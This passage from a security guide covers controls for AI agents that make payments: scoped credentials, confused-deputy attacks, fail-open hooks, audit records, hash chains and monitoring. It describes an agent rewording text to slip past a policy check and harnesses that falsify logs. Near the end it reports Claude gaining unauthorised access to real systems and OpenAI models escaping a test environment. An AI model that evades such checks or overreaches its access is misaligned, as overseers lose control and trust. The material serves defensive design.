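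For the €1,400 invoice, the credential might permit one payment of up to €1,400, to one supplier's account on file, within five minutes. A thief who copied it could do little except pay the supplier what the company already owed, whereas a stolen permanent payment token could be used until somebody noticed. The service that issues these credentials has to check the invoice and order itself, because a manipulated agent could otherwise request a credential for a forged invoice.

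When agents share a token, the target system cannot tell them apart, and revoking the token stops all of them, which makes staff reluctant to revoke it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and to prove its identity again before every privileged call.

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that narrow, short-lived credentials have limited the damage from incidents in cloud systems. This is plausible, although her company has a commercial interest in the subject. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford lab on trustworthy AI, told the same outlet that no large long-term study yet compares incident rates between organisations that adopt specific technical controls and those that rely on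 broader governance.

### Permissions that have gone stale

A permission can stop being appropriate between the time the system grants it and the time the agent uses it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company's agent sorts customers' support tickets and looks up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges properly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on saved permission decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a check each time. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

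Developers save permission decisions to make agents faster. *ElephantBroker* (2026), for example, describes a system that returns a saved verdict in under five milliseconds when an agent repeats a call with the same arguments. But saved decisions can also let attacks through. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks the operations programs request from the operating system. The paper attributes 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded against this system to saved decisions that allowed too much.

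Saved decisions are especially unsuitable for payments. The first payment of €1,400 in the example was correct, but an identical request an hour later should fail, because the company owes nothing more on that order. A system that reused its earlier "allow" would pay the invoice twice. A system could reasonably save facts that rarely change, such as which tools the agent may use, if it discards them as soon as those permissions change.

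Even a fresh check can be wrong when several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents working on a task that allows one purchase. Each may buy one item, so together they buy two. Similarly, two copies of the accounts-payable agent could each find that the company had paid a supplier nothing that month, and each send €1,400 for a different order without a clerk's approval. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so that the check on the second request includes the first.

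A reservation also helps when the bank's reply doesn't arrive. The payment may have gone through, so the money should stay reserved until the payment system has checked with the bank whether it did. Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request with the same identifier, which lets the receiving system recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead form a new plan, split the payment or use another tool, so the identifier no longer matches. Tracking the supplier's invoice number and the amount still owed is safer than relying on the tool call's identifier.

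### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a procurement agent. To save time, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent follows them, changing contracts and approving payments with a valid credential, and the logs look legitimate.

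Narrower permissions would reduce the damage, but the payment system must also identify who is behind each request. It can then allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have the right to perform it. In another example from the agencies' guidance, an employee asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the employee is outside the IT group that holds such privileges. Checking the employee's own rights would have prevented the deletion.

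The harness or another trusted component has to supply the requester's identity, because the model could copy a false one from an email. Each tool in the workflow also needs its own identity. In the procurement scenario, a request from the compromised tool should have had only that tool's few rights, even after passing through an agent with more rights.

Suppliers' emails need different treatment, because the people who send them have no authority over the company's payments. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from information that would widen its permissions. If the user has already approved Alice as a recipient, the agent can look up her address in a trusted directory. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, somebody with authority has to approve him as a new recipient. Similarly, the agent can use an invoice to find out how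 much a supplier is claiming, but not as authorisation for a new bank account.

### Missing routes and failed checks

An enforcement point protects only the routes that pass through it. If the accounts-payable company put its rule in the harness, it could leave another route open, as Railway did with its API. A program written by the agent could then send a request straight to the payment system if it found a credential. To prevent this, the company could enforce the rule inside the payment system. Or it could give the payment credential only to the enforcement point and block connections to the payment system from anywhere else.

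When a permission check breaks, a system can fail open, letting the action through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. Claude Code lets users write hooks that inspect a tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks the call if it exits with code 2, but after any other error Claude Code shows the user the error message and continues. A crashed Python script normally exits with code 1, so a typo in a security hook could disable the check for every call. Newer versions let users choose to block the action when a hook fails, but by default most actions still go ahead.

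The payment system should fail closed. If the policy service is down for an hour, about 50 invoices wait, and few suppliers would mind. The company still needs an approved way to make an urgent payment by hand, or someone will be tempted to switch the check off. A tester can stop the policy service, delay its reply, or make it return nonsense, and confirm that the payment waits each time. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a tool-call checker with 13 automated tests that check it fails safely when individual components break. Running such tests after every update would catch a check that had begun to fail open.

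### Rules that match text

Many enforcement tools search commands for forbidden words. For example, a sample hook in Anthropic's documentation searches for `rm -rf`. Any rule that looks for `rm`, including this one, misses deletions made by other means.

A tool's description is not a reliable guide to its effects either. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that descriptions can omit side effects, and supplements them with trial runs and an analysis of the tool's source code. *AgentBouncer* checks effects more directly by examining each system call. In one of its tests, a tool performed an apparently harmless job while trying to delete a file of protected password data. The text of the tool call gave no sign of this, but the attempt was visible at the operating-system level, and *AgentBouncer* blocked it.

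Checking at this level also blocks some harmless operations. *AgentBouncer* wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.42% of ordinary tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result, because most tools could continue without the denied operation. System-call checks still can't verify that a payment is going to the right supplier, since a correct payment and a fraudulent one may be indistinguishable at the operating-system level.

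### The Aegis results

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source enforcement layer that intercepts a tool call before it runs and extracts the text from its arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It compares that text with 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as attempts to read password files, and applies the company's own rules. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. If the arguments are too large or too deeply nested to extract in full, Aegis fails closed by treating the call as suspicious.

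Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test but wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

At 10,000 calls a day, a false-positive rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 calls wrongly stopped, and a person who needed a minute to clear each one would spend two hours a day on them. The rate could be very different in practice, because all six mistakes were legitimate database queries containing "OR", a word that also appears in a common type of attack. An agent that never queries a database might have almost no false alarms, while one that often writes such queries could have far more. Six mistakes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 500 calls were a random sample of an agent's work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, or roughly 40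 to 260 calls a day.

The 48 out of 48 result is even less informative about real attacks. Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from known techniques, and Aegis's patterns also cover known techniques. Measuring Aegis's success rate against real attacks would require a representative sample of what attackers try, and attackers change their methods when something blocks them. The paper acknowledges that Aegis may miss new variants. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the figures and shares two authors with the Aegis paper, also says that the tests are not a comprehensive benchmark and calls for independent replication.

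Other tests report much weaker results for similar methods. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that a text-pattern filter on its own caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. In *AIRGuard* (2026), 8.8% to 9.9% of attacks succeeded against a system that checks an agent's authority as it works, depending on the model. Two competing defences let through 18.7% to 26.4% in the same comparison. These percentages come from different attacks, so we can't use them to rank Aegis against the others, but they show how much a result depends on the test set.

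Stricter checking blocks more attacks but also more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested one system at two settings. The default blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions, while the strictest setting blocked every attack and 36% of the legitimate actions. If the strictest setting had the same effect on the accounts-payable agent's 400 daily payments, it would wrongly stop 144 of them each day, and staff would probably switch it off within a week.

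Aegis does not cover calls made outside the software library it modifies, so a company still has to close other routes. Its sample database rule is meant to keep an agent from changing data by blocking any query that contains words such as "UPDATE" or "DELETE". As is usual with text matching, the rule as printed would block some harmless queries, such as one that reads a column called "LAST_UPDATE", and miss some harmful ones, such as a call to a stored procedure (a program kept in the database) that changes records but has none of the blocked words in its name. A database account with read-only access avoids both problems, because the database allows reads and rejects any change.

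Aegis can also use a language model to turn a plain-English policy into a rule. This saves time, but the company should test the new rule on calls it knows should pass or fail, because a mistranslated rule may still look convincing.

### What a rule cannot judge about purpose

The payment rule can check that an order exists and that the account number matches, but not whether the company should have placed the order. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to what they call structural policies, such as requiring approval before a particular tool runs. They leave rules like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an open problem, because compliance depends on meaning and context.

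Companies can replace some judgments about an action's purpose with factual checks. The rule above would block the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example because no order for it exists. The phrase "already ordered" in the finance policy therefore does more to keep the agent within its task than either spending limit.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, which makes a plan from the trusted task and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan and sends only the calls that don't fit to a reasoning model. An instruction hidden in an invoice cannot alter the plan, because the system made the plan without using the invoice. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, people often delegate a job before anyone knows all the steps it will take. A legitimate but unexpected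 step then looks much like an attack, and the reasoning model may misjudge it.

Zhou and Zhang also observe that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. An agent could prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or by sending a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. It may need every permission it requests to use the outside service, even if the task could be done without that service. A reviewer considering a request for wider access should therefore ask whether a less intrusive method would work. A rule that only compares calls with existing permissions can't determine this.

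### Checklist for permissions and policies

An assessor should run these tests in a copy of the system with dummy suppliers and no connection to a real bank.

| Gap | Sign of it | Test | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only on paper or in the prompt | Nobody can point to the code that applies it | Send a forbidden payment directly to the payment system with the agent's credential | The payment system's log shows the refusal and the rule behind it |
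| Credential broader than the policy | A permission such as "create payment" with no further limit | Use the credential for each action the policy forbids | A refusal each time |
| Shared or long-lived token | Several agents use one token, or it has no expiry date | Revoke one test agent's token; try another after it expires | Only that agent stops, and the expired token fails |
| Stale permission | The system checks at start-up or saves its decisions | Withdraw a permission during a session and repeat the action | The next call fails |
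| Limits counted separately | Each agent keeps its own total | Send two payments at the same moment that exceed the limit together | One goes through and the system holds the other |
| Confused deputy | The target system knows only the agent's identity | Ask for a payment as a user with no payment rights | A refusal that names the user |
| Route around the enforcement point | The target accepts connections from elsewhere | Contact it from the agent's sandbox without passing through the checker | The connection or the request fails |
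| Failing open | Nobody knows what happens when the checker stops | Stop the checker, delay its reply and make it return an error | The payment waits or fails every time |
| Text matching | The rules are lists of forbidden words | Delete a dummy file with a command that is not on the list | The operating system or the target refuses the deletion |
| Too many false alarms | Staff ask for exemptions or switch the checker off | Replay a week of ordinary calls with execution switched off | A measured rate that the system's owner has accepted |

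## Records that show what the system did

Suppose a supplier calls in March to ask why it never received €1,400 for its January invoice. The company believes its accounts-payable agent paid the invoice. Staff can only find out whether the payment rule worked correctly in January or an attacker got around it from what their systems recorded at the time.

### What a payment record should contain

For a payment, an audit record with these eight fields would probably be enough:

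| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Time, and a reference number that every system involved also records | Which entries in different logs belong to the same payment |
| The agent, its version, and the person or system that started the task | Who was behind the request |
| Supplier and order number | Whether the company owed the money |
| Amount | Whether the payment was within the limits |
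| Account paid | Where the money went |
| The rule's version and its decision | Whether the policy in force at the time allowed the payment |
| The approver, and the exact amount and account they approved | Whether the approval covers this payment |
| The bank's reply | Whether the money left |

Engineers are also working on a common minimum for all agents. A July draft at the IETF (2026), the organisation that develops internet standards, lists seven items that audit events must record. They include the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action requested and the decision. (An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and replaced it with a new version.)

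Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the new version's minimum still does not require recording the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A company could meet this minimum by recording that the agent requested "create payment" and that the system allowed it, without recording the account number.

### The five dimensions of auditability

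Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must be able to establish about an action, and propose ways to measure each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage*: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: the average share of required fields that survive for each recorded action |
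| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Phase coverage*: the share of phases, such as approval or retry, that appear in the record. *Gap burden*: the total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Was it allowed? | *Decidability*: the share of rules that the record can settle. *Detection latency*: the time between a violation and the point when the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Completeness*: the share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. *Depth*: the average length of chain recovered |
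| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | *Strength*: one of four levels, from none to signed. *Verification cost*: the time needed to check the whole record |

Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes 400 payments in a day and 380 of them appear in the log. Action coverage is 380 ÷ 400 = 95%. If each entry contains six of the eight required fields, record fidelity is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. Fidelity excludes the 20 payments that have no entry. Across all 400 payments, the log contains 2,280 of the 3,200 required fields, or 71%.

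Even with 95% coverage, the 20 missing payments, at up to €10,000 each, could add up to €200,000. They are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a payment sent by an unusual route is more likely both to be wrong and to be missing from the log.

Commercial products can also leave some access routes out of their records, so coverage is worth checking for each route. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record for each session of these two agents, containing the prompts, responses, tool calls and verified user. The beta version excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company that uses any of these excluded routes would need another source of records for those sessions.

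Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what score is good enough and offer no evidence on where to set the threshold. For payments, requiring 100% coverage seems reasonable, because the company can compare its records with the bank's statement, which lists every payment.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

An average can hide the loss of the field that matters. Suppose a log is missing two fields, the account paid and the bank's reply. It still shows that a clerk approved €1,400 to an account ending in 208 and that the system allowed a payment of €1,400, but it can't show that the money went to that account.

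Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Each rule π needs a set of fields. If one of those fields is absent from every log entry that could help decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable". Logging more payments in the same format would not help, and neither would better analysis. The auditor could settle the matter with the bank's statement, which contains the missing account number, but that is a different record from the log.

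The company's payment rule requires six checks. Two of them use the account number, to check whether the account matches the supplier's record and whether payments to it have passed the monthly total. The log can therefore settle at most the other four. It also can't reliably show how much the company still owed, because any of the 20 unlogged payments may have already paid off an order.

Microsoft's audit logs had a similar gap in 2025. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports the discovery on 4 July that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the audit log showing it. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the gap was in the details stored with each Copilot event. An auditor could have seen that an employee had used Copilot, but not necessarily that Copilot had opened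 a confidential file. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the fix can't recover the details missing from earlier records.

### Refusals, retries and hand-offs

Many logs contain only the actions that succeeded. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a customer's information to an outsider. The log shows the database query and the email. It doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of these steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one the agent reworded to get past the check.

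If a log covers nine of an agent's ten phases, phase coverage is 90%, whether the missing phase had one step or a thousand. Gap burden distinguishes these cases. It is also hard to know whether a phase went unrecorded or never took place. For payments, the log can record "no approval required" instead of leaving the field blank, so that a blank always indicates a fault.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, exactly as released and found that its saved records omitted some refusals. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused them and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The saved records looked complete, but in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model they were missing replies that contained several calls or an invalid argument.

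Logs also commonly omit hand-offs between agents. Suppose an employee asks an assistant agent to settle a supplier's overdue invoices, and the assistant passes the job to the accounts-payable agent, which calls the payment tool. The chain of responsibility has four links: the tool, the accounts-payable agent, the assistant and the employee. If the log identifies only the first two, attribution depth is two and completeness is zero, because no payment can be traced back to the employee.

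When a group of agents approves payments together, nobody may be able to explain a particular payment, even if each agent keeps a good log of its own part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe this problem and recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents. Another IETF draft proposes that each participant produce its own records, in a form that links the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. In either arrangement, the agents need to pass on the same reference number with every request.

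Auditors can recover some information without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so an auditor with the right key can estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but only 22% to 24% when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. It can't recover unlogged details such as an account number.

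### Keeping the agent away from its own log

In the agencies' patching scenario, the agent that deleted the firewall logs could write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Those logs might have shown which outside computers had connected to the network, so deleting them could remove evidence of an intrusion. If the agent's own log is on the same disk, the evidence of who ordered the deletion may be lost too.

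An agent should not be able to change or delete its own records. The harness can send each entry to a separate logging service that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. An attacker who takes over the harness could still submit false entries from then on, but could not alter or remove entries already logged. Old logs eventually need deleting, and a person can approve that with a credential the agent doesn't have.

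### What a hash chain or signature proves

Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity on four levels. Level 0 has no protection, as in an ordinary database table, where anyone with write access can alter an entry unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, which doesn't allow entries to be deleted or reordered but doesn't link them cryptographically.

At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If someone changes the account number in entry 200, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 201. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 200 and recompute every later hash. To detect this, someone outside that person's control needs to hold a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint.

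At level 3, the entries are signed with a private key, and outsiders can verify the signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the entry was true, that the log is complete, or that nobody changed the entry before it was signed. For example, if the company signs January's log in March, after the supplier complains, an employee could have altered the log in February.

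Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the program that writes a log falsifies it. They added a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and modified aider to falsify its log during 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain verified all 28 logs, as expected, because it protects whatever text goes into it, whether or not that text is accurate. But suppliers often offer such logs as audit trails, and a customer may take "tamper-evident" to mean "accurate".

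Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. In another test, the researchers made one hard-to-spot change in each of 115 records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, working three to a record and deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

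The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words. The log should therefore label each entry with the component that wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning. That reasoning may help investigators decide where to look, but like the "confession" in the PocketOS case, it is weak evidence of what happened.

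### A second record from another source

The same researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their remedy is a second record from a source the harness doesn't control. They routed all the harness's messages to the model through a logging program, and separately recorded the processes it started and the files it changed. A program then compared this second record with the harness's log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or alteration.

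The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records when the rules were fixed in advance. An earlier test is less convincing. It found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. The number of false alarms fell to one after they added more exemptions. All the tasks were short programming jobs, so the method may need considerable work to suit other agents.

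A ledger that records only messages can also contain false information. In one experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger recorded the false result. The separate record of processes contained the failed test's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The bank already keeps a second record of payments, so the company can compare the bank's statement with its own log every evening. This can reveal payments missing from the log, like the 20 in the example. A payment that appears only in the log may have failed or never existed.

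Each line of the statement should match only one log entry. Otherwise, a duplicate entry for a genuine payment would pass the comparison. Dai and colleagues found this weakness in their own method. A model that knew the rules reused genuine sentences from a record, and all 35 attempts passed. After the researchers allowed each item to match only once and fixed a flaw in that version, all 50 further attempts failed.

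The bank does not know whether a clerk approved a payment, so approvals need another independent record. A separate approval service can keep this record, as long as neither the agent nor its harness can write to it.

### Checking an operator's claims

"A person approves every large payment" is the kind of statement that companies make to customers and auditors. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version would be:

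> From 1 to 31 March, whenever version 3 of the finance policy required a clerk to approve a payment, a clerk approved the amount and account number before the money left.

The bank's statement lists the payments, and the approval service's log lists the approvals. If the log is complete, a single payment that needed approval and has none contradicts the claim that every such payment was approved. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every payment on the statement. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true and names the missing record.

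Zhao illustrates these verdicts with an invented company that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Because the server's log for that period is complete, this email disproves the claim. While moving its storage, the company lost the server's log for the hour in which another email was sent. That email may have been approved, so it would be wrong to report a violation.

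The firm also has a signed agent log with three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signatures are valid, but they can't show who sent the fourth. The agent's log could never have supported the claim by itself. It would be identical whether the agent sent only three approved emails in March or also sent an unapproved one and left it out, so no method that reads only the log can tell which happened.

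Zhao applies the same approach to six common claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls, and match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | Each action with its details, compared in both directions with an independent record | Actions that bypassed every recorded route |
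| "A person approves every external transmission" | A permission from a separate server that covers the exact action and was valid at the time | What the person understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy version in force, and the records of actions and approvals | Whether the agent followed rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose nothing identifying" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hashes checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus an independent record | Events that no second record covers |
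| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The version tested, a repeatable run, and results for each data source beside a trivial method | Performance in a new deployment |

The last row matters because a single score can be misleading. On a benchmark that Zhao helped build, a set of rules for detecting excessive permissions scored 0.654 out of 1, but flagging everything scored 0.601 and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources.

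Zhao has not tested the approach on a real agent, and it takes substantial work. A buyer could start with the shorter "Auditability Card" from Nian and colleagues, which has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. According to their sample card for Aegis, the tool-call firewall, Aegis records only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

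### Privacy and storage

A complete record of everything the agent reads would include suppliers' bank details and anything else people send to the mailbox. It would also be large, because a harness usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps and each adds 50 kilobytes. Saving the full input at each step takes 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,500 kilobytes per invoice, or about 4.2 gigabytes a day for 400 invoices. Saving only what is new at each step takes 400 megabytes a day, and saving only the eight payment fields would take perhaps 400 kilobytes a day.

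The second record also takes up storage. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses each rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every copy.

The company can keep the eight fields for years and the emails and model inputs for a few months. It should keep the emails and inputs for longer than suppliers usually take to complain, so that the forged email is still available when someone looks for it. Staff should also be able to suspend deletion when they suspect an incident.

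Access can differ as well. Anthropic lets an organisation's owners export up to 180 days of audit logs, which identify chats by number and leave out their titles and content. Only the primary owners can export the content, through a separate process. (The 180 days are slightly less than six months, so a company with a legal duty to keep logs that long should export them regularly.)

Sometimes a company can check a rule without storing the sensitive value. For example, it could hash the approved account number and the number of the account paid, then compare the hashes. With an ordinary hash, somebody could recover an account number by hashing every possible number until one matched, but including a secret key in the calculation prevents this. A mismatch would show only that the money went to the wrong account, and the company would need the bank's record to find out whose it was. Nian and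 colleagues list hashing, redaction and selective recording as possible compromises, but do not establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

### Checklist for records

An assessor should alter or delete only dummy entries, in a test copy of the log.

| Gap | Sign of it | Test | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing actions | The log and the bank's statement have different totals | Make test payments by every route and count the entries | Each payment appears exactly once in both |
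| Missing fields | Entries show the tool but not the account number | Apply each finance rule to one payment, using only the log | A clear answer for every rule |
| No refusals or retries | The log contains only successes | Make the system refuse a request twice, then accept it | All three attempts, in order, with reasons |
| Approval recorded only by the agent | No separate approval log exists | Add a false approval to the agent's log | A comparison with the approval service exposes it |
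| Broken chain between agents | Their logs share no reference number | Trace a payment back to the person who started the task | Every agent and person in the chain |
| Agent controls its own log | The agent's account can write to the log's storage | Try to change and delete a dummy entry with the agent's credential | A refusal, and an entry for each attempt |
| Rewritable hash chain | Nobody outside holds a checkpoint | Change an old entry and recompute all the later hashes | The check against the outside checkpoint fails |
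| No second record | The harness writes the only account | Remove one genuine payment and add an invented one | The comparison finds both |
| Poor retention or access rules | Nobody knows how long logs last or who can read them | Request a payment from several months ago; open the log as an unauthorised employee | The complete record, and a refusal |

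## Monitoring, alerts and stopping a running system

Monitoring means that a person or program examines the records soon enough to act on them. A company can have complete records and no monitoring if nobody opens the log until a supplier complains in March about a missing January payment. A good log can show why the payment never arrived, but by then it is too late to recover the money.

Monitoring also differs from prevention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on "asynchronous monitoring", which reviews what agents have already done, and "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes. A company that says it "monitors all agent activity" may mean that someone only reads a sample of the logs once a week, so an assessor should ask how soon after an action someone would notice it.

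### From an event to a stop

Suppose a forged email leads the accounts-payable agent to replace many suppliers' account numbers with a thief's. The company limits each unapproved payment to €2,000 but hasn't yet added any of the gates or rules proposed in earlier sections. The agent makes 50 payments an hour, so if each is for the full €2,000, the company loses €100,000 an hour.

Before the payments stop, a detection rule (a condition that a program checks against the records) has to match the suspicious payments and trigger an alert. The alert has to reach someone on duty with the authority to act. That person then has to suspend the agent, revoke its credentials and halt any work it has delegated.

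If all this takes three hours, the company loses 3 × 50 × €2,000 = €300,000. The three hours might break down like this:

| Step | Time taken | Lost by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| The detection rule runs once an hour | 60 minutes | €100,000 |
| The alert waits in a shared mailbox | 75 minutes | €225,000 |
| The person who reads it looks for someone allowed to stop the agent | 30 minutes | €275,000 |
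| That person finds out how to stop it, and does | 15 minutes | €300,000 |

A better detection rule could save this company at most €100,000, while sending the alert to a phone that someone has to answer could save up to €125,000 and would probably cost less.

Any of these steps can also be missing. The rule may depend on a field that the log doesn't contain. The alert may go to an employee who has left, or to one who receives so many false alarms that they ignore it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem at the company, where reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false positives and so left flawed model-training environments in use for longer.

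The authority to stop a system is easy to overlook because it isn't a technical matter. An engineer on the night shift may see the payments leaving but have no permission to interrupt the finance department's work. The company should let whoever is on duty pause payments without asking. If an unnecessary one-hour pause costs €500 in staff time and late invoices, and an hour of fraud costs €100,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.5%. Restarting can require a more senior person, because waiting costs much less than fraud.

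If nobody is on duty at night, the agent should not be making payments at night.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New destinations | A first payment to an account, or a connection to an unfamiliar host | The company has a new supplier |
| Unusual sequences of tools | A change of bank details, then a payment to that supplier within the hour | The invoice was waiting for the new details |
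| Repeated refusals | The payment system refuses ten requests in ten minutes | The order database is down |
| Spending | The hourly total is far above normal | It is the end of the month |
| Changes to permissions | The agent's token gains the right to create suppliers | Somebody planned an upgrade |
| Silence | The log receives no entries for 15 minutes | No invoices arrived |

Total spending is a weak signal here, though it is the most obvious one to watch. With an average invoice of €1,500, the agent pays out €75,000 in an ordinary hour, so the fraud raises the total by only a third. A thief who diverted payments on genuine invoices wouldn't change the total. Watching for payments to new destinations would reveal both kinds of fraud.

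A fault can also show up in the number of steps agents take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a group of agents in which a small flaw causes endless replanning and handing over of subtasks, until the extra tool calls strain the system. Even if each call is permitted, the company could catch this by tracking the average number of tool calls per completed invoice and investigating if it rose from 20 to 60.

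A stopped log needs its own alert, because a program that searches the log for suspicious entries won't find any if nothing is being recorded. It is hard to choose how long the log can be silent before the alert is sent. If invoices arrive at random at an average rate of 50 an hour, one or two of the 96 five-minute periods in a working day will be empty by chance, while an empty quarter of an hour would occur about once in 30 years. Real invoices arrive in bunches, which makes long gaps more common. A more reliable method is for the harness to send the logging service a short "still running" message every minute, even when there is no work. The alert has to come from the logging service or another separate machine, since a harness that has failed can't report its own failure.

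### Why a valid identity looks normal

Ordinary security tools look for signs of an intruder, such as known malicious software, failed logins or a login from an unfamiliar place. A manipulated agent may show none of these, because it uses its own credential, from its usual server, to call a tool it calls every day.

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They add that companies typically tune detection models to recognise normal behaviour, so a false identity can go unnoticed until someone confirms a problem. Similarly, monitoring raised no alarm during IBM's penetration tests.

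To recognise the problem, the monitor needs a description of what the agent was supposed to do. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models' cybersecurity skills to give their monitor the scope of each exercise, and to end the exercise if the model exceeds it. For the accounts-payable agent, a monitor could compare each change of bank details with the record of phone calls to suppliers. A change with no matching call is suspicious even though the credential is valid.

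The agencies also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. For example, a status message that reads "updated postal address" when the database shows a new account number is a good reason to investigate.

OpenAI recommends combining three sources of monitoring data. The gateway that checks access shows what the agent attempted and under whose authority, the machine's security software shows the machine's state, and the harness can often show what the action was for. A security team that receives only the first two may not notice that a payment is going to a thief.

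### Anthropic's late discoveries in 2026

Anthropic took up to three months to notice three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, even though it had records of them. The earliest was in April. Anthropic found the incidents after it began reviewing its test transcripts in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began.

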